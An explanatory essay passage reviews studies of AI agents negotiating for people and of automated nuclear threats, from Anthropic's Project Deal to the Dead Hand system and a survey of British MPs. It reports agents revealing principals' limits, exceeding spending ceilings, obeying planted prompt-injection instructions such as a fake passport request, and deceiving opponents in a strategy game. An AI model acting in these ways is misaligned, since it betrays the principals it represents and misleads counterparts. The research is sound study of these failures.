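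The structure of the game also matters. In the collective-risk game, a generous program can save its owner's money as well as everyone else's, while in a prisoner's dilemma it always costs its owner something. But the game's structure can't explain why delegation increased cooperation in de Melo and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma and reduced it in Terrucha and Köbis's, or why one set of dictators gave less through AI and another gave more. Part of the difference between the dictators may be that Tontrup and Sprigman's chose whether to use ChatGPT, while some of Terrucha and Köbis's had to delegate.

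Pessimism about the other player can't explain all of Terrucha and Köbis's results either. Someone who expects the other side to defect should cooperate less in a stag hunt but has a reason to yield in chicken. If people do yield less through a machine, they may be expecting the other side to back down. Each principal would then have a reason to program the machine not to yield, without wishing the other any harm, and if both reasoned this way, they would crash.

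## What happens when AI agents negotiate for people?

Having an AI agent haggle for you is usually a weak way to commit to a position, because the other side can rarely check the agent's instructions, the person it represents can often change them, and the agent sometimes reveals its limit or breaks it. Telling an agent to be tough doesn't reliably get better terms, and in Anthropic's experiments, using a better model helped more. Most of this evidence comes from agents that negotiated with other agents or with a script, so it can't show whether people resent a tough agent or the person who sent it.

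### A better model or a tougher one?

In December 2025, Anthropic ran Project Deal, a market in which AI agents traded goods for 69 of its employees. Each agent had $100 to spend. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most powerful model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that employees handed over the goods afterwards. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

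Anthropic compared prices for the same items in different markets. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is about a fifth of the $12 median price. In one case, the same employee sold the same broken bicycle to the same colleague for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

The employees didn't seem to notice. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. So a target who does badly against a better agent may feel no resentment, though these targets were dealing with colleagues and spending Anthropic's money.

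Anthropic had Claude read the interviews to identify employees who had asked for an aggressive negotiator. Their agents were not significantly more likely to sell an item. The items they sold went for about $6 more, but these employees had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic controlled for asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers, but this difference was not significant either.

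This is weaker evidence against bargaining hard than it seems. Adjusting for the asking price is right if the aggressive sellers owned better things, but naming a high price may be part of bargaining hard, in which case the adjustment removes some of the effect Anthropic wanted to measure. The estimate for buyers is also imprecise. Its p-value of 0.778 implies a margin of error of about $4 either way, so aggressive instructions could have saved buyers more than a better model did.

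In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, employees in six offices traded books. Anthropic re-ran every trading session dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again affected an agent's results more than the instructions did.

Tougher bargaining did help AI agents win a board game. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a variant of Risk in which four players fight over 12 territories. Each player has a secret goal and can make private deals with the others, but nothing enforces the deals. In games between AI agents, telling an agent to propose more self-serving deals raised its win rate from 22.2% to 30.9%. Fewer of its deals went through on the first proposal (51.5%, down from 68.5%), but it still reached a deal in about 95% of its negotiations. Because the other agents nearly always agreed to something,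 a demanding agent ran little risk of ending up with nothing. That risk is greater for a camera seller whose buyers can go elsewhere.

### The person behind the agent

*Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote instructions for buying and selling agents. Each agent faced many counterparts, so the experiment could measure how much its results depended on the person who instructed it. That person affected the results as much as the information and code the agents shared, and often more. Results varied at least as widely as when people bargained with each other directly. The instruction writer's personality and gender helped predict how well an agent did, even though the agent knew neither, and the pattern was sometimes the reverse of the one between people.

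These findings are easier to reconcile with Anthropic's than they first seem. Anthropic compared agents with and without aggressive instructions, whereas the other experiment captured every difference in how people write instructions. One such difference is "machine fluency", the researchers' term for the ability to get an agent to pursue what you actually want. Telling an agent clearly what a camera is worth to you, and why, might help more than telling it to lowball.

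A target takes a risk by predicting an agent's behavior from what they know of its principal, because some patterns reverse between the two. For example, a seller who always gives in to her friends might have an agent that never does.

### What a firm can set

A firm can choose much more about its agent than its tone. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents over a supply contract. Only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The agents took turns proposing a quantity and a payment, and the deal lost value with every round of delay.

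| What the firm chooses | What changed |
|---|---|
| How patient the prompt makes the agent | Accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides split the gains |
| Vendor | With the same model on both sides, buyers got 40% of the gains on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's |
| Strength of the model | The weakest models let one side sign a loss-making contract in 19.2% of negotiations, mid-range models in 0.6% and the best in none |
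| Numbers only, with no messages | The buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, while Google's stronger models shifted towards the seller |

An agent that loses little by waiting can turn down more offers, so the other side has to offer it more. A firm's real patience depends on factors such as its cash and stock. But the firm can enter any number for patience in its agent's prompt, which Liang and Xu describe as a free choice.

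Neither side had to prove its patience in the experiment, because the prompts stated both sides' patience as a fact. A real supplier would have to take the buyer's word for it, and every buyer has a reason to claim endless patience. If the supplier doesn't believe the claim, the two agents may take longer to agree. The 90% figure therefore shows how valuable a known bargaining position is, but a firm would still have to make its position known.

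It might be easier for a buyer to find out which company made the seller's model, and knowing this would help him judge how hard to push. When Alibaba's best model sold to the best models from the other two companies, it kept only 27% of the gains, while Google's kept 48%. A more capable model doesn't always negotiate better, since Alibaba's was the weakest seller against rivals despite being highly capable by other measures.

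### Limits that slip out

A delegate adds credibility only if the other side can see what the delegate will do. AI agents often tell the other side their limit, but they can't prove that it is their real limit.

In Project Deal, an employee's agent advertised for a bicycle and said it could spend up to $100. The seller's agent asked for $75 and settled for $65, so revealing the budget may have done little harm. It did more harm in *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), where nine models, all now old, bought and sold cars, electronics and property in simulated sales. The instructions told buyers not to reveal their budget unless they had to, but many revealed it when the seller asked. Sellers then moved their price towards the budget, sometimes above the list price, and some buyers accepted.

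Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured what people lose when an AI agent negotiating for them reveals the limit they set on what it may accept. In the benchmark, the agent negotiates things like refunds, medical bills and deposits against a script. If the agent reveals the limit, the script offers exactly that and won't go further. Seventeen models with downloadable weights revealed the limit in between 2% and 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. All but one revealed it more often than they accepted a deal that broke it.

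In one negotiation, a broadband company had offered a customer a $140 credit. Her agent asked for $165 but added that she would file a formal complaint if she got less than $145. The threat gained her $5, but it also revealed the smallest credit that would avoid a complaint, and she got exactly $145.

Liu also tested a simple rule-based agent that never revealed its limit. It captured 70% of the gains available to a faithful agent, but none once Liu added a sentence disclosing the limit. With two of the language models, forcing a disclosure reduced the share of available gains captured by about 30 percentage points when a deal still went through. Liu notes that the script is harsher than today's AI negotiators, which often fail to exploit a limit they know.

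This is compatible with Schelling's advice to make a commitment visible, because the agents in Liu's benchmark revealed the worst terms their principals would accept, which are different from a commitment.

### A buyer's agent with a ceiling

Suppose the camera buyer values the camera at $190 but sends an agent that can't pay more than $130. The seller values it at $110 and names one final price, which for simplicity is either $130 or $170.

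| Seller's final price | The agent has a $130 ceiling | The agent has no ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| $130 | Seller gains $20, buyer gains $60 | Seller gains $20, buyer gains $60 |
| $170 | No deal | Seller gains $60, buyer gains $20 |

If the seller can verify the ceiling, she asks $130, because asking $170 would get her nothing. The ceiling triples the buyer's gain, from $20 to $60, unless the seller is so annoyed that she keeps the camera.

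If the seller can't verify the ceiling, her choice depends on s, her estimate of the chance that it is real. Asking $170 earns her an average of $60(1 − s), and asking $130 earns her a guaranteed $20, so she asks $130 only if s is above two thirds. If s is one half, she asks $170, and an agent with a real ceiling turns her down. The buyer then gets nothing, although he would have gained $20 without a ceiling.

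Having the agent announce the ceiling wouldn't help much, since an agent without one could send the same message. A higher ceiling would help, just as a lower minimum helps a responder. The seller would meet a ceiling of $150 if s were above one third.

Now suppose the agent reveals that the camera is worth $190 to the buyer. The agents in Liu's benchmark made the same mistake. A seller who believes the $190 figure but doubts the $130 ceiling will ask for nearly $190. The buyer wants to prove the ceiling and hide the $190, but an agent given both numbers may reveal the wrong one, so he would be safer not telling it about the $190.

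Giving a buying agent a low spending limit might help it get a better price even if the seller never learns the limit. Zhu, Sun and colleagues found that agents with large budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, even though all the agents had been told to get the lowest price they could. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points larger with the smallest budgets than with the largest, partly because an agent that keeps to a small budget can only buy at a large discount.

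### Calling the agent off

Project Deal gave employees no way to stop an agent, but Anthropic says people shouldn't use agents this way in the real world. Liang and Xu's experiment also left out the controls that firms place on real purchasing agents, such as approval rules and human sign-off. Those controls are sensible, but they let a supplier ignore an agent's final offer and wait to hear from the manager.

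In 30% of the situations in Liu's benchmark, the principal tightened the limit after the negotiation had begun. Of the deals that agents made after such a change, 13% met the old limit but not the new one. The agents in those deals were softer than their principals wanted, so a principal who decides to get tougher during a negotiation can't be sure that the agent will follow.

Liu didn't test what happens when a principal relaxes the limit after the other side has refused to meet it, which is the change that matters most to a threat's credibility. An agent would presumably follow that order too, at least most of the time.

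### Does the agent hold to its instructions?

Language models are less reliable at keeping to a price limit than eBay's automatic refusal. In Zhu, Sun and colleagues' simulated sales, the share of purchases that exceeded the buyer's budget ranged from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for a small model from Alibaba. Every model stayed within budget when the budget was at least the list price, so all the breaches happened with budgets below it. The overall rates therefore understate how often the models broke a limit set below the list price, as any limit meant to push the price down must be.

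The models in Liu's benchmark accepted terms worse than the principal's limit in 1% to 26% of negotiations. They also obeyed planted instructions (prompt injection), such as a fake compliance check requiring a passport number, in 5% to 57% of cases. Most of these models are small, and the best commercial models may do much better.

Even a small chance that an agent will exceed its price ceiling can weaken the ceiling if the seller can keep making offers. Suppose the camera seller can verify the $130 ceiling in the agent's instructions but thinks there is a 12% chance that it will pay $170 anyway. If she can name only one price, asking $170 earns her about $7 on average, so she asks $130. But if she can ask $170, be refused, and then ask $130, she loses nothing by trying the higher price first. She will do so every time, perhaps with a sad story to persuade the agent.

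The principal can prevent this by enforcing the ceiling outside the model. Liu added ordinary code that checked every binding step one model took, which stopped nearly all of its unauthorised deals. The code didn't stop the model from revealing limits, so it didn't significantly improve the agent's overall record. That failure hardly matters to a principal who wants the other side to know the ceiling. The language model can negotiate while a fixed rule blocks any deal above the ceiling, and the seller has to verify only the rule.

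### Keeping their word

An agent can stay within its principal's limits and still lie to the other side. O'Neill and colleagues compared how often people and AI agents kept the unenforceable deals they made in the conquest game. Forty people played 82 games, each against three AI opponents, and AI agents then played from the same starting positions.

| Player | Share of agreements honoured |
|---|---|
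| People | 65.4% |
| AI agents, drawn from six models | 70.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest players | 77.7% |

People were significantly less reliable than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the difference between people and the mixed group of agents could easily be chance (p = 0.43). The abstract's broader claim, that people are significantly less reliable than AI agents, holds only for the first comparison.

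Gemini also deceived its opponents in 31.2% of its negotiations, judging by the private reasoning it wrote before its messages. The mixed group did so in 20.2%. A model can apparently mislead people quite often and still do most of what it agreed to.

How honest an agent is depends partly on what its principal tells it to do. When O'Neill and colleagues told agents to deceive where necessary, the share of agreements they honoured fell from 70.6% to 62.2%, and their win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%. An opponent who knew only which model the agent used would not have known about this change. The agreements were mostly promises to help or not to attack, however, and nobody has measured how often AI agents carry out their threats.

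### When the target is an AI model

The target of a threat may also have an AI agent, and a threat can work on an AI model only if the model takes it into account, which some models don't. In Zhu, Sun and colleagues' sales negotiations, weaker buying agents sometimes kept haggling after the seller had stated its lowest price, until the 30-round limit ended the talks.

Other models respond to a commitment much as game theory predicts. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 high-stakes dilemmas for AI models, 379 of them games of chicken. Six models played against copies of themselves. In one condition, each model read that the other party intended to yield. In another, it read that the other party had signed a binding contract to yield, with penalties and independent monitoring.

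| What each model read about the other party | Games in which both held firm |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% |
| It intends to yield | 26% |
| It has signed a contract to yield | 38% |

The models exploited the other side's promise more often after a contract than after a message, so the contract seems to have been more credible. But the crashes resulted from the experiment's design, because each model read that the other side was bound to yield when neither was. If both sides had really signed such contracts, both would have yielded.

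By the same logic, a model should yield to an opponent who is bound to hold firm. This is a guess, because Cobben and colleagues tested only promises to yield, and a model might treat such a commitment as extortion and refuse to reward it. The models also had no reason to doubt the contract, because the scenario presented it as fact rather than as the opponent's claim.

The choice of model also matters. With no messages or contracts, both copies of Claude Opus 4.5 yielded in 97% of the chicken games, compared with 40% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. An opponent who knew he was facing Opus 4.5 would have little reason to yield. A principal who wanted to use Opus 4.5 to threaten someone would have to overcome its reputation for yielding.

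### People on the other side

Only two of the studies had people bargain with AI agents. Agents faced other agents in Project Deal, Project Swap, the supply-chain study, the simulated consumer sales, GT-HarmBench and the agent markets in *Agentic Interactions*, and Liu's agents faced a script. None of these studies could show a person getting angry at an agent and walking away.

In O'Neill and colleagues' game, people drove harder bargains than the agents did and seldom promised to send troops to help an opponent (0.06 promises per deal, compared with 0.38 for the mixed group of agents). But the study measured what people did, not what they thought of the agents or of anyone behind them.

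The other is Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*. They had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different, private amount to each player. On every turn, one player proposed a trade and the other two accepted or declined. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help from the same model:

- an adviser, which suggested a move
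- a coach, which commented on the player's own idea
- a delegate, which made the move itself

More people preferred the adviser (44%) than the delegate (19%), but only access to the delegate significantly raised a group's total gains. Players using the adviser or the coach often changed or ignored good proposals. By proposing better trades, delegates also raised the gains of people who weren't using AI by 21.6%.

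These delegates looked for trades that both sides would like, so they gave people little cause for resentment. Players also decided privately on each turn whether to use the AI, and the other players presumably couldn't tell. In Godazgar and colleagues' experiment, when people could see an "AI" label, they gave the player behind it worse terms.

The preference for an adviser is also a problem for anyone who hopes to use AI as a commitment, because an adviser leaves the final decision to a person, who can still give in. If people dislike delegating a few chip trades, they may be even less willing to delegate a threat they can't take back.

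A principal who delegates bargaining to an AI agent will have to decide how it should behave towards people. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, suggest setting its warmth and dominance, each on a scale out of 100. Warmth is how much the agent attends to the other side's interests and feelings, and dominance is how hard it pushes for its own side's interests. People struggle to show a lot of both at once, but an AI agent could sympathise with a buyer about the price of cameras while refusing to go below $150. If firm limits backfire because of hostility, this is the combination to try, though buyers may find it creepy.

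Vaccaro and Curhan propose a research programme but have no results yet. Among other questions, they leave open whether people resist a dominant machine as they would a dominant person. The answer may depend on the target's alternatives. They cite an experiment by Sinaceur and Tiedens in which showing anger won concessions only from people with poor alternatives. A domineering agent selling a camera for $150 might get that price from a buyer who has to photograph a wedding on Saturday, but lose a buyer who has found a similar camera for $155.

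## Are automated nuclear threats more credible?

In survey experiments, British adults thought Russia was more likely to carry out a nuclear threat if a computer controlled the launch than if Vladimir Putin did. Members of Parliament saw no clear difference in likelihood, but they were more willing to give way when a computer controlled the launch. All participants were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, which a real government would find very hard to prove.

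### The officer in the bunker

The nearest real example is Perimeter, a Soviet system also called Dead Hand. According to Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, it entered service in 1985. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System* describes how it worked once somebody had activated it:

1. Sensors looked for signs that a nuclear weapon had exploded on Soviet territory, such as radiation, tremors and changes in air pressure.
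2. If they found any, the system checked its communication links to the war room of the General Staff.
3. If the links worked and no more signs of attack appeared for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shut down, since somebody was presumably alive to order a counterattack.
4. If the links were dead, launch authority passed to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker.

Perimeter could then fire command missiles, which would broadcast launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles. Beudot says there were three officers in the bunker, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a single man with a launch button. In both accounts, the system determined who had launch authority, but a human decided whether to launch. An American planner would have had to guess what that person would do. Fear of retaliation would hardly have stopped an officer who believed his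 country was already in ruins.

*The Dead Hand* (2009) describes interviews suggesting that Perimeter may have needed no human approval, though some people doubted that the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Even a fully automatic version would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. That error wouldn't have set off Perimeter, because nothing had exploded.

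WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a 2009 *Wired* article in which two Soviet insiders say that Perimeter was meant to restrain their own leaders. A leader who saw a doubtful warning could wait, because the Soviet Union could still hit back if he died. Moscow didn't advertise the system, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation called the *Wired* article a "public unveiling". The aim of restraining leaders might explain the secrecy, since a secret system can still reassure the leaders who know about it, even though it can't deter an enemy.

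### The Estonia scenario

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) studied a much more aggressive use of automation, to protect a conquest. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound to help defend. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, and Putin is still in power. He publicly threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

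Participants read one of two versions of this threat, or both.

| | Human control | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off a launch | The first sign of NATO using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia | The same threat, plus an announcement that AI will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or deployment of strike aircraft |
| Who has the last word (2023 survey only) | "Ultimately, Putin would make the final decision" | "Ultimately, a computer—rather than Putin—would make the final decision" |
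| What British and American intelligence agencies confirm | Putin has given the order | Putin has given the order and the system is on |

Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times:

- with 800 UK adults in September 2023
- with about 1,060 UK adults in February 2024, without the sentence about the final decision
- with 117 MPs in October 2024, again without that sentence

Each adult read one version. The MPs read both, in random order, because comparing each MP's two answers makes it easier to detect an effect in a small group. According to Schwartz and Horowitz's 2025 draft, everyone first read a vaguer warning from Putin that didn't mention nuclear weapons.

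To measure credibility, they asked for the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. To measure effectiveness, they asked how strongly people would support or oppose Britain joining other NATO forces in crossing it.

The two versions differ in more than who decides. The automated one includes an extra public announcement and is easier to trigger, because NATO could set it off by launching a missile or deploying aircraft, without attacking anyone in Estonia. Readers might also infer that a leader who would turn on such a machine is unusually reckless. The experiment therefore can't show how much of any difference comes from taking the decision away from Putin.

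### What the public believed

In the 2023 survey, people put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher when the threat was automated. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the line: 20% did so under the automated threat, compared with 10.9% under the human one. Still, between 42% and 47% supported crossing it, depending on the version.

Schwartz and Horowitz estimate in the draft that the automated threat's greater credibility explains a little over a quarter of its effect on giving way. The estimate is rough because the experimenters randomly assigned the threats but not people's beliefs about them, but it suggests that automation also affected people in some other way.

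In 2024, people again found the automated threat more credible. They were also somewhat less willing to cross the line, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports a credibility gap of over 13 points among more than 1,000 British citizens, presumably the 2024 sample. If so, dropping the sentence about the computer's final decision didn't make the automated threat less credible. There is therefore fairly good evidence that automation makes the public believe a threat, but the evidence that it makes the public give way comes mainly from the 2023 survey.

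Simply mentioning nuclear weapons also had a large effect. In 2023, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use one rose from 35% after the vague warning to 56% after an explicit threat, and support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. These figures combine the human and automated versions, so automation explains some of the change, but a government could get much of the benefit without building an automated system.

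### MPs who gave way without believing more

The draft reports the MPs' average answers. On the seven-point scale, a higher number means more opposition to crossing the line.

| | Vague warning | Human control | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use if NATO doesn't cross it | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

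Automation made almost no difference to the threat's credibility. But the share of MPs who supported crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower under the automated threat than under the human one (p ≈ 0.02). That difference is only ten or eleven people in a group of 117, and the shift on the full scale was small, at 0.18 points.

MPs who read both versions may have guessed what the experiment was about and reacted more strongly to the automated one to please the researchers. But in that case, they should also have raised their estimates of the chance of nuclear use.

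Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The first is that MPs gave the same best guess for both threats but felt less sure of it for the automated one, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God in case hell is real. Giving way to the threat would do limited harm, while a nuclear war might be infinitely bad.

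This explanation works only if MPs dislike unknown odds in themselves. Suppose one MP is certain that the chance of nuclear use is 39%, while another thinks it is equally likely to be 9% or 69%. The average risk is the same, so an MP who weighs only expected losses should make the same choice in both cases. Treating nuclear war as infinitely bad doesn't remove the need for this assumption, because a 39% chance of infinite loss is also a reason to give way to the human threat. Many people do dislike unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion, but the survey didn't measure it.

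The second explanation is that MPs thought they could more easily justify backing down if they could point voters to an unprecedented machine. The machine would then shift blame away from the *target* of the threat. A prime minister who would look weak for yielding to Putin might look sensible for yielding to a doomsday computer. Schwartz and Horowitz could test this by telling some MPs that the public would never learn about the automation. If MPs wanted an excuse, the effect should disappear for that group.

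MPs might also have expected a worse war from the computer than from Putin. The credibility question was about the use of at least one nuclear weapon, so an MP could give the same answer for both but expect the computer to be harder to stop after the first launch.

### Did automation make Russia look worse?

Schwartz and Horowitz expected the automated threat to make Russia seem more threatening, increase support for military spending and reduce support for nuclear disarmament. In the 2023 survey, the threat had no significant effect on any of these. They didn't ask the MPs about these outcomes, for lack of space.

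They suggest that the answers could not rise much because many were already at the top of the scale. Suppose 80 out of 100 people call Russia extremely threatening, the highest available answer, after the human threat. The automated threat might alarm all 80 even more, but the survey would not record the increase. Only the other 20 could give a higher answer.

The credibility result supports this explanation. People who think a nuclear attack is 12 points more likely should normally feel more threatened by the country that would launch it. If their ratings of the threat from Russia don't change, those ratings may already have been near the top of the scale.

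Compared with the vague warning, explicit nuclear threats made Russia seem more threatening, increased support for a significant rise in defence spending, and reduced support for disarmament. Leaders usually prefer vague threats, so a government that switched to an automated threat would probably provoke these reactions, even if automation itself did not strengthen them. The threat's benefits would come during the crisis, but the target would take years to rearm.

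Even without a ceiling effect, the question about threat wouldn't quite measure perceived hostility, because unreliable machines can make a country seem more dangerous without making it seem to mean more harm. In the scenario, Putin had also invaded an ally and threatened to bomb Britain, so most people were probably already sure he was hostile. A fairer test of whether automation looks hostile would use a country whose intentions were less obvious, such as one automating its defences against an invasion.

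### Who benefits from the fear of accidents?

In the 2023 survey, automation added over 13 points to the perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake, even if NATO stayed behind the line. Among MPs, the difference was under two points and not significant. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have more faith in the testing a government would do before turning on such a system.

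They also think fear of accidents might help the country making the threat, because a frightened target may back down. This makes sense if backing down ends the danger. They recount Schelling's example of a climber who is roped to another person and moves closer to the edge of a cliff to get his way. The other climber has good reason to give in, because the first can then step back.

In Estonia, giving in might not end the danger. Russia would presumably leave the system on for as long as it wanted to keep NATO out, and the computer could still mistake an exercise for an attack and launch. This is the case in the earlier threat model where the machine sometimes punishes a target who complies. The target's choice then depends on how much risk it can avoid by giving in, which can be roughly estimated from the MPs' answers.

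| Perceived chance of nuclear use | Human control | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| If NATO crosses the line | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| If NATO stays behind it | 26.3% | 28.2% |
| Risk that giving way avoids | 12.2 points | 10.9 points |

By the MPs' own estimates, backing down therefore reduced the risk slightly less when the threat was automated than when Putin controlled it. In the public's 2023 answers, automation similarly raised the perceived risk of crossing the line by 12.3 points and that of staying behind it by over 13, so it gave people no extra reason to back down. Both groups were nevertheless more willing to back down when the threat was automated.

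The subtraction is only approximate, since people may have imagined an accident at any time over several years but an attack within days. They may also have assumed that Russia would turn the system off once NATO backed down. If they didn't, their greater willingness to give way looks more like general dread than a calculation about risk. Dread may lead survey respondents to give way, but a government with time to think could conclude that giving way would leave it nearly as exposed as before. A country that wants to use the fear of accidents as leverage should therefore promise to turn the system off afterwards, and make that promise believable to the target.

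### Proving that the machine is on

Schwartz and Horowitz told survey respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was active, because they wanted to compare two strong threats. But this confirmation removes the hardest problem for a real government, which is to convince its enemy that it has handed control to the system.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* explains that leaders hate giving up control of important decisions, so claims that they have done so invite doubt. If automated threats work, every nuclear power has a reason to pretend to have an automated system. Few governments would risk sharing the source code to prove that theirs is real.

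Schwartz and Horowitz suggest several things that could make the claim more believable:

- a public announcement, which puts the leader's reputation at stake
- a demonstration of the system
- intelligence that the target gathers for itself
- desperate circumstances, such as a war the country is losing
- an autocratic leader who doesn't trust his own military

These would help to varying degrees. A demonstration, for instance, wouldn't rule out a secret override.

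They also argue that the target doesn't need to be certain the system is real, and that a reasonable chance might be enough. That is plausible, but their surveys never varied how certain people were, so they can't show how quickly the effect fades with doubt. Suppose the 12.3-point gain in credibility over a human threat shrinks in proportion to the target's doubt that the system is on. The gain would be about 6 points if the target thought there was an even chance, and about 2.5 points at one chance in five.

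The MPs' answers suggest that official confirmation may not be enough either. If they had fully accepted that a computer would launch automatically, they should have put the chance of nuclear use close to 100%, not 39%. Suppose a working system would launch 95% of the time, and MPs who dismissed it would have kept to the 38.5% they gave for Putin. An average of 39.1% then implies that they saw only about a 1% chance that the machine was in control. They may have assumed that Putin could still call off the launch, since their version didn't mention who had the final decision. They may also have expected the sensors to fail, or not taken the scenario literally.

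### An American dead hand

In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States build its own "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". In Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*, they argue that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and military AI are shortening the time between detecting an attack and being hit by it, so the president might not have time to make a considered decision and send out orders.

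The United States has never had an automatic nuclear trigger, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*. Its closest equivalent to Perimeter was the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which used rockets to broadcast launch orders, but a person had to decide to use it. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated the authority to launch nuclear weapons in some circumstances, but only to people.

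The proposal addresses a different problem from the one in Estonia. Lowther and McGiffin worry about whether the United States would be able to retaliate after a nuclear attack on its cities, since few people doubt that it would want to. Automation adds most to a threat's credibility when carrying out the threat would be irrational, as with Putin's, and least when the victim has strong reasons to strike back.

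A system designed to save time would probably have to respond to warnings rather than wait for explosions as Perimeter did, which would expose it to false alarms like the one in 1983. It could also be misled by bad data. The operators of VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike, fed it mostly information that confirmed their suspicions. This contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983, when Soviet forces went on higher alert during a NATO exercise.

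Jessica Cox and Heather Williams (2021), who are fairly optimistic about AI in nuclear forces, say it could improve early warning and find weaknesses in command systems, but they want accountable humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz prefer to strengthen the forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, since a country that can still retaliate later doesn't have to decide within minutes.

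They also warn about hacking. In war games run by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, many teams that could hack the enemy's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the teams with that ability launched a nuclear attack. A system built to reassure its owner could therefore make an enemy more likely to strike first.

### Promises to keep a human in control

The United States, China, Britain and France have each publicly committed in some form to human control over nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. These commitments are political statements rather than treaties. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments find it fairly easy to disavow the idea of an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons, but haven't formally committed to renouncing it. New START, which limited American and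 Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

The most recent understanding between the United States and China is also informal. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, the two presidents discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed not to launch any major military operation "without a human being involved", but he didn't mention nuclear weapons specifically. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

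Nuclear powers have been less willing to accept the principle when it comes from others. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. According to Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China, India and Pakistan must therefore have abstained.

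Three of the countries that voted against the resolution had already promised to keep humans in control, so a vote against it doesn't necessarily mean that a country wants automated launches. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote to a broader dislike of international rules on AI. But the votes do show that nuclear powers would rather make this promise on their own terms. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference, according to Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report.

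Schwartz and Horowitz want more nuclear powers to sign a binding ban on automated launch and write it into their own laws. They admit that checking compliance might be impossible. An inspector would find it about as hard to confirm that a system is off as a target would to tell whether it is on. A ban would still make it harder for a leader to use an automated system for coercion, because the target has to know about the system, and announcing it would mean admitting to breaking the ban.

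The effect of a ban would depend heavily on its wording. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements need to turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. A promise that a human will be "involved" would permit Perimeter, as usually described, because an officer in the bunker made the final decision. It might also permit the machine in the Estonia scenario, since Putin ordered the threat.

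## How do opponents read unmanned and autonomous forces in a crisis?

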